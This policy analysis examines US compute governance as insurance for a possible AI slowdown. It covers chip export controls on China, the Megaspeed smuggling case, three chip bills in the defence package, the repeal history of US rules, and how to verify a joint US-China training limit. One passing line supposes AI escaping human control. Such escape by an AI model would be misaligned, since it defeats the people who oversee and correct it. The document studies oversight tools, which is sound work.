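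The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips roughly matched the computing power that all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But none of them had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

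### How long the Megaspeed case took

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. US investigators suspect that it also smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November 2026.

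The case became a scandal in October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials thought a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her and resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusation groundless.

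For compute governance, the delay matters more than the scandal. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the American inquiry began in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS inspected the company at about the same time. But BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Those 17 months were long enough for five consecutive 90-day training runs. Trump said his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had simply been careful not to upset China.

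Even then, experts disagreed about what the listing did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to chips made abroad, as nearly all of Nvidia's are. BIS replied that other rules already covered those chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS and adds that, under the listing, officials refuse licences by default. Officials who wanted to halt a training run would need to settle questions like this in advance.

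### How many chips got through

Smuggled chips are hard to count. Huang told senators that diversion happens at the level of "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times, and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

If each chip cost $35,000 including its share of a server, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in purchases would have bought about 130,000 chips. The company could have diverted at most that many, and far fewer if Alibaba was renting much of the equipment outside China. But 130,000 H100-class chips could do four training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days, so a few buyers of this size could matter.

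Singh cites a better estimate for rented chips in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute for Progress says remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned about 860,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. On that total, a quarter share would mean renting one chip for every three they owned, or about 290,000 more. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce the renting if BIS enforces it.

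Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which US rules don't allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, they may have rented the chips, used smuggled ones, or both. An inspector could look for rented chips in bills and customer records, but a smuggled chip may leave no trace after it crosses the border.

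### Three bills in the defence package

The Nvidia scandal made it much easier to pass new controls. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote that congressional leaders and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to include three bills in the annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to publish the final text within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

| Bill | What it would do | Value for a slowdown |
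|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | High outside the US, none inside it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access | Mostly indirect |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking tools for China, after talks with allies | Slower growth in chips that outsiders can't track |

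The details have kept changing. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, but three days later Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the newer one would let them do so with American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

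The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. But the House version contained no comparable chip restrictions and passed by only 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, removed from the bill.

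### What rivalry can supply

Location checks and records of who rents 1,000 chips work the same way whether officials are worried about the Chinese army or about AI escaping human control. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to choose a location-check method, write a standard for it and follow up on chips that fail the check. Otherwise, a government would have to start that work after alignment began to look hard.

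Rivalry with China also brings votes for export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January 2026, long before the Nvidia scandal. Scott, a Republican, opened Huang's Senate hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, and OpenAI support all three bills.

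Safety rules for American developers have a harder time getting through Congress. The FRONTIER Act would set federal safety standards for powerful models, but its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, may have to advance it without her Republican co-author. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has just over two dozen of the chamber's 435 members.

Rivalry with China makes a tool more likely to exist but less likely to suit a joint slowdown. As an invented example, suppose a location check has a 30% chance of becoming law as a safety measure and an 80% chance as a measure against China. Suppose also that the safety version, if passed, has a 50% chance of covering American chips and being acceptable to other governments, while the China version has only a 15% chance. The overall chance of a useful tool is then 15% for the safety version and 12% for the China version, so the China version's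 better chance of passing doesn't make up for its worse fit. The 15% chance assumed for the China version may be too low, since Congress often finds it easier to amend a working law than to pass a new one.

Export controls might also help by keeping Chinese developers further behind, because the American lead limits how long the US could slow down alone. This only helps if the American government is willing to give up some of that lead. Bessent describes the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Under this administration, a longer lead would probably not result in a slowdown.

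### What controls aimed at one country miss

The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips that leave the United States, so American officials could end up knowing more about a Thai cloud company with 1,000 chips than about a Californian laboratory using a million. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing is in the United States, so even with perfect compliance the act would cover at most a quarter of the total. The share would be smaller still because the act can't reach Chinese chips.

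Blocking China's access to foreign compute can also make its computing harder to monitor. Suppose Chinese developers use 100 units of compute and rent 25 of them in countries where operators keep records that American officials can demand. The US then cuts off the rentals, and the developers replace 10 of the lost units with chips made in China. Their total falls to 85, so the export controls have succeeded. But the compute that American officials can't see rises from 75 to 85, which makes a joint US-China limit on compute harder to verify.

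For the same reason, someone who cared only about verification might prefer legal sales to a ban. Under the January rule, BIS would have had a Chinese buyer's security measures and customer checks on file, whereas it knows much less about a data centre full of Huawei chips. The US could sell trackable chips to buyers who accept inspections and withhold the machines for making untracked ones. The defence bill would withhold both the chips and the machines. The argument against selling is that it would increase China's total compute, perhaps by a great deal, and narrow the American lead.

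China's shift to its own chips has begun but is far from complete. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, but other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in making the controls look successful.

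It isn't clear how much of this shift the controls caused. Chinese companies ordered few H200s even when Washington was willing to allow the sales, which suggests that Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless of the controls. Either way, the growth of Chinese chipmaking limits how long any plan that relies on Nvidia's chips can work.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Trump told Fox News in November that the US could allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He had also put off tougher limits, according to American media reports, and said just before a summit with Xi Jinping that it was a bad time to insult China.

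China can bargain by offering or withholding its own exports. It had suspended a ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and other industries need, and the suspension was due to end in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and that the US-China trade truce has a January deadline. A negotiator who needs the minerals may be willing to give up a chip control, even if safety officials have come to depend on the records it produces.

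If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the president will have less freedom, for at least 18 months, to trade away the Blackwell ban. But bargaining could also help safety. Beijing wants better chips, so Washington could offer licences to Chinese data centres that accept inspections. That would be better than trading the ban for farm purchases, though members of Congress who voted to keep the chips out of China might disagree.

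### The dialogue with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

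Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

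These commitments are a start, but they don't limit how much computing either country may use or set out how one would check on the other. A promise about military decisions is especially hard to verify, since it concerns what happens inside a command centre. The incident channel could be more useful for a slowdown, because a government that suspected a breach could ask about it privately before accusing anyone. The talks may be awkward, though, because Bessent's department helped write the November chip rule.

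### What it would take to verify a joint limit

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations in both countries for one year. Such a run needs about 325,000 H100s for 90 days. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned enough chips for two such runs at once, while the five largest American owners had enough for 37.

Under today's system, American officials could see some of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Chinese officials would have no comparable view of American computing.

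| Task | What exists now | What the US would have to change | What China would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | US export records | Register chips at home, including Google's and Amazon's own designs | Register Chinese-made chips and declare smuggled ones |
| Check where they are | Nvidia's software on some chips abroad | Cover domestic chips and let China take its own measurements | Allow checks on its territory and build them into Chinese chips |
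| Identify large users | US rules on Chinese customers abroad | Apply the rules to American customers | Require the same records from Alibaba, Tencent and others |
| Check for forbidden training | No joint system | Admit inspectors that China trusts | Admit inspectors that the US trusts |
| Question a suspected breach | An agreed incident channel | Answer questions about its own companies | Answer questions about its own companies |

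Registering American chips would need a new law, because export controls don't cover a chip that Google makes for its own data centre in Iowa. The members of Congress who support the three bills are voting to restrict a foreign rival, and some of them would oppose the same duties for American companies. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised investigations of Nvidia and of the administration's chip exports. They could add a registry to the FRONTIER Act. Its current draft would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors, but neither measure would show Beijing where American chips are.

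Smuggled chips would be the hardest part for both sides. A Chinese company that declared 5,000 smuggled Blackwells would give American prosecutors evidence against whoever sold them. To get companies to declare honestly, the US would have to promise not to use the declarations in export cases, or let a neutral body hold the details and publish only totals. Many members of Congress would see this as a reward for smuggling. But the undeclared chips could be enough to break the agreement. At the assumed price, Megaspeed could have bought at most 130,000 H100-class chips. Gathered in one place, that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven and a half months.

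Beijing already distrusts American checks on chips. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, and it would probably object to a location program that reports to Nvidia's servers. Washington would object just as strongly if Huawei's servers tracked chips in Virginia. The delay method would partly solve this, because each country could put its own servers near the same data centre, measure the distance independently, and read the program's code.

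A chipmaker could still copy the secret keys inside its chips for its government. China would have to trust Nvidia not to do this, and the US would have to trust Huawei. Inspectors would therefore need to count chips in person, at least in the largest data centres, and compare the totals with the registry. Both countries would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites they now treat as secret.

The US could prepare for this without waiting for a treaty. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could choose a location check whose code is public and whose measurements don't depend on Nvidia's servers. It could also keep the registry separate from the investigators who prosecute smugglers. Neither step would weaken the controls on China much, and Congress could then extend the same check to American data centres. China could test a similar check on Huawei's chips. The two governments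 could use their dialogue to try the method at one data centre in each country before either had to decide whether to slow down.

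## What the repeal of US rules shows about durability

Like an insurance policy, a compute governance rule helps only if it is still in force, and still works, when governments need it. A rule's durability is the chance that this will be true, and it is part of q in the insurance formula. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US government began three new pieces of compute governance on top of its older chip controls, and none of the three remains in its original form.

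### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make AI developers report to it. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were.

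The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defence. BIS reasoned in its Federal Register notice that the armed forces would depend on AI models, so officials needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable. It sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. But it took until September, more than ten months after the order, to propose a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

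President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS had not finished the quarterly rule and no longer had an order requiring it to. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order another survey as long as Congress kept renewing the act. An extension passed in December 2025 ran only to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

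### Customer checks for American cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as neither enacted nor finalised.

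This proposal rested partly on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, calling for identity checks. Biden's order added the reports on AI training, as BIS explained. The new administration could have dropped those reports and finished the identity checks under Trump's own order, so hostility to Biden's policies can't fully explain why the proposal stalled. The high upper estimate of its cost probably contributed.

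### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of government. The rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the Commerce Department to require licences for listed goods and technology. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes three tiers of countries: exempt allies, a large middle tier with capped allowances, and embargoed countries such as China, which could buy effectively no advanced chips. The middle tier included Israel, Iceland and much of the EU, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, and this made the rule unpopular with friendly governments.

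The rule had licence exceptions for allies, for small orders, and for companies that develop and produce the chips themselves. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that it also introduced export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Nvidia, which had opposed the rule, welcomed the decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era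 AI export controls* (2025). Some AI companies had supported the rule.

The department then struggled to produce a replacement. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft rule that, much like the Diffusion Rule, would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. It withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* and Bloomberg Government confirmed in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

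Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule was still law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the Commerce Department could not suspend a rule by press release without first notifying Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). GAO can't force BIS to enforce the rule, so its decision changed little in practice. But the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still be liable, because the government has five years to bring a case.

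Dropping the Diffusion Rule also weakened an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in Singapore or Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

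BIS told them on 31 May 2026, over a year later, that it hadn't. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, add that BIS let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. FDD, a think tank that wants tougher controls, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the gap may have let American companies sell many high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, though nobody has published a count.

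BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule with its November 2026 rule on remote access, in which it said the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The new rule abolished the country tiers, the controls on model parameters, and the exceptions for allies and small orders. But the administration, which had called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", was stricter than its predecessor on data centres serving Chinese companies. Its licence-free limit for them is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed as a small order, and WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies.

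### Why some rules lasted

Other rules came through the same change of government, or have arrived since.

| Rule | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training reports | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | In force for 15 months; Trump revoked the order |
| Cloud customer checks | Executive orders under emergency powers | BIS never finished the rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation under the 2018 export act | On the books for 22 months, never enforced |
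| Core chip controls | Regulation under the same act | In force since 2022, loosened and tightened since |
| Due Diligence Rule | Regulation under the same act | In force since 2025, tightened in 2026 |
| State AI laws | State statutes | One in force, two starting in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU legislation | Duties on the largest models since August 2025 |

A rule's durability may depend more on whether legislators wrote the duty into the law themselves than on whether the rule rests on a statute. The Diffusion Rule and the core chip controls both rest on the 2018 export act, but only the chip controls survived. A president can revoke an executive order in a day but can't repeal a Californian statute. Trump signed an executive order directed against state AI laws in December 2025 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), and Illinois's governor signed a new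 state AI law seven months later. The evidence for this explanation is still thin, because the state laws are young and Congress could override all of them at once.

A rule's cost to powerful companies explains less about whether it survives than one might expect. The requirement to file training reports would have cost developers very little, yet it ended, while the core chip controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars and remain in force. Lobbying seems to affect how strict a rule is more than whether it exists. Nvidia's lobbying over the H200, for example, loosened the licence requirement without ending it. Executive Order 14409 on AI security was also loosened before Trump signed it in June 2026. Under an earlier outline, developers would have been asked to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. After companies complained, this was cut to 30 days in the signed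 order, according to Defense One (2026).

The Due Diligence Rule is a useful comparison because BIS published it one day after the Diffusion Rule, under the same law and the same outgoing president. It required chip factories and packaging companies to do more to check their customers, and it created lists of approved chip designers (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The new administration kept those lists and tightened the requirements in November 2026. The most visible difference between the two rules is that the Due Diligence Rule aimed to stop restricted buyers from getting chips made, while the Diffusion Rule also limited sales to friendly countries.

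Support from both parties is the explanation that best fits these cases. A House amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) calls chip controls "a bipartisan priority across multiple administrations", and the votes on chip bills support this. But every federal rule in the table that lasted was aimed mainly at China. No measure aimed at AI safety has had support from both parties, so these cases can't show whether one would last if it did.

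The change of government clearly mattered, since the federal measures ended or stalled just after it. The three measures should therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence about durability. But the change can't explain everything, because the same administration wrote and withdrew the draft of March 2026.

### How long a rule might survive

Suppose that a rule has the same chance h of repeal every year and never comes back. The chance that it is still in force after t years is:

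survival = (1 − h)^t

A rule with a 30% chance of repeal each year has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of surviving four years. The 30% is illustrative, but the US record gives a similar figure. The core chip controls, the reporting duty, the Due Diligence Rule and the Diffusion Rule (until BIS stopped enforcing it) were in force for a combined total of about 7.6 years, with two repeals, which corresponds to a 23% chance of repeal a year. Because there were only two repeals, both soon after the same election, the true figure could plausibly be 10% or 50%.

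The worked example set q at 0.25. If survival is 24%, q can be at most 0.24, even if every surviving tool works and governments always use it. The table assumes that governments need the tools after four years and that tools still in force have a 50% chance of working and being used. It sets the premium close to zero, as the cheaper tools would justify, and keeps the other numbers from the worked example.

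| Yearly chance of repeal | In force after 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years | q at 4 years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 0.41 | +13.1 |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 0.33 | +10.1 |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 6% | 0.12 | +2.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.03 | −0.8 |

At a 30% chance of repeal each year, the tools are still worth building, but only because they are cheap. With the original premium of 3 units, their value would be about −0.6. This estimate is slightly too low, because a repealed rule stops costing money and officials can no longer abuse it. If repeals come at the end of each year, the rule would be in force for 63% of the four years on average. Reducing the premium and the harm from abuse in proportion raises the value to about +1.3.

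Assuming a constant yearly chance of repeal also ignores that repeal is more likely at some times than others. Suppose a rule starting in January 2027 has a 10% chance of repeal in each ordinary year, and an additional 50% chance when a new president takes office in January 2029. The rule would have an 81% chance of lasting through 2028, but only a 33% chance of lasting until January 2031. Someone who expects the hardest decisions about AI before 2029 should worry much less about repeal than someone who expects them in the 2030s.

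### Rules that come back

The survival formula assumes that a repealed rule is gone for good, but governments can bring one back. Let r be the chance each year that a missing rule returns. If the rule starts in force, the chance that it is in force after t years is:

in force = r/(r + h) + h/(r + h) × (1 − r − h)^t

With h at 30%, four years and the same assumptions as before:

| Yearly chance of return | In force after 4 years | q | Value |
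|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 0.12 | +2.4 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.17 | +4.4 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.26 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.31 | +9.6 |

If a repealed rule had a 50% chance of returning each year, it would be about as useful after four years as a rule with an 11% yearly chance of repeal and no chance of returning. One case suggests that 50% may be realistic. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and had a partial replacement in force 18 months later, which is about the delay that a 50% yearly chance would produce.

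A repealed rule can return faster if some of the work behind it survives. BIS took 88 days to get from Biden's order to its survey, nearly as long as the 90-day training runs in the earlier examples. It would presumably take less time now, because the questions and definitions are already written. California, New York and Illinois also reused the order's threshold of 10²⁶.

If Congress strikes down a regulation under the Congressional Review Act, the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same form", as Pillsbury explains. BIS, not Congress, ended the Diffusion Rule, so it could still write a similar one. Legislators who want to keep the option of a similar rule should prefer repeal by the agency.

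A gap in the rules does more damage to some tools than to others. If a reporting duty disappears for a year and then returns, officials will have missed a year of training runs but will hear about the next one. If a chip registry disappears for a year, officials lose track of every chip sold in that time, and those chips will keep working for years. Records of chip sales therefore need more protection than training reports. A legislature could, for example, require sellers to keep the records even when no agency is collecting them.

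There is plenty of evidence for the view that the tools are too fragile to count on. The one federal duty to report training runs lasted 15 months, and nothing mandatory has replaced it. The June 2026 order brought back some similar tasks, but only as voluntary ones. It covers models based on their hacking ability rather than their training compute, and it forbids agencies to require licences for AI products. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Even the November rule is interim, and BIS may not have had the legal authority to issue all of it.

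There is also evidence that US officials keep bringing the tools back because they need them, without having to change their minds about Biden's rules. The Trump administration abolished Biden's reporting duty, and 16 months later it was asking developers for early access to their models. In 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend a model that was unusually good at hacking. It dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and then restricted such rentals by another route. The cloud proposal's idea that providers should know their customers also came back, this time for data centres abroad.

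The optimistic reading seems right for rules that help against China or hackers, but too hopeful for the rest. No federal agency has regained the right to be told about a large training run before it finishes, which is one of the things a slowdown would need most. An advocate might reasonably assume a 50% chance that chip controls and customer checks abroad would return after a repeal, and a 10% chance that training reports would. That would cut the value for training reports in the table by more than half. The EU's notification duty makes up for some of this, but American officials would depend on the European Commission to share what it learned.

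### What the November elections change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so from January 2027 they can decide which AI bills reach a vote. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A safety bill that only Democrats want will therefore probably not become law before 2029.

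Even without a new law, the promised investigations of chip exports may make existing rules more effective, because an agency has more reason to enforce its rules if its officials expect to testify. An administration would also find it harder to let a rule lapse for a year without explanation. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, which gives members of both parties some reason to act.

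A president can't revoke state laws, and these may spread faster now that Democrats have flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and taken full control of six more states.

Congress could undo all of this by overriding state AI laws. The latest draft of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than it is, so stricter ones would remain if a later Congress repealed it. If a bill instead replaced every state law with one federal standard, repealing it would leave no protection until the states legislated again. Other drafts before Congress include one that would require tests of certain AI models before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing.

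The survival formula suggests how hard legislators should try for a statute. A federal statute with a 5% yearly chance of repeal has an 81% chance of lasting four years, while an executive order with a 30% yearly chance of repeal has a 24% chance. So a bill needs only about a 30% chance of passing to be worth as much after four years as an order that a president is certain to sign. But 5% may be too optimistic for a law that passes on a party-line vote. The FRONTIER Act could pass that way, in which case it would lack the bipartisan support that the durable chip controls had.

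A law with an expiry date can also last a long time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950. Over the last 40 years it found two lapses totaling about 13 months, so the act was in force about 97% of the time. But in 1953 Congress let four of the act's seven parts expire, including those with the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices. One of the parts it kept contains the power to demand information from companies.
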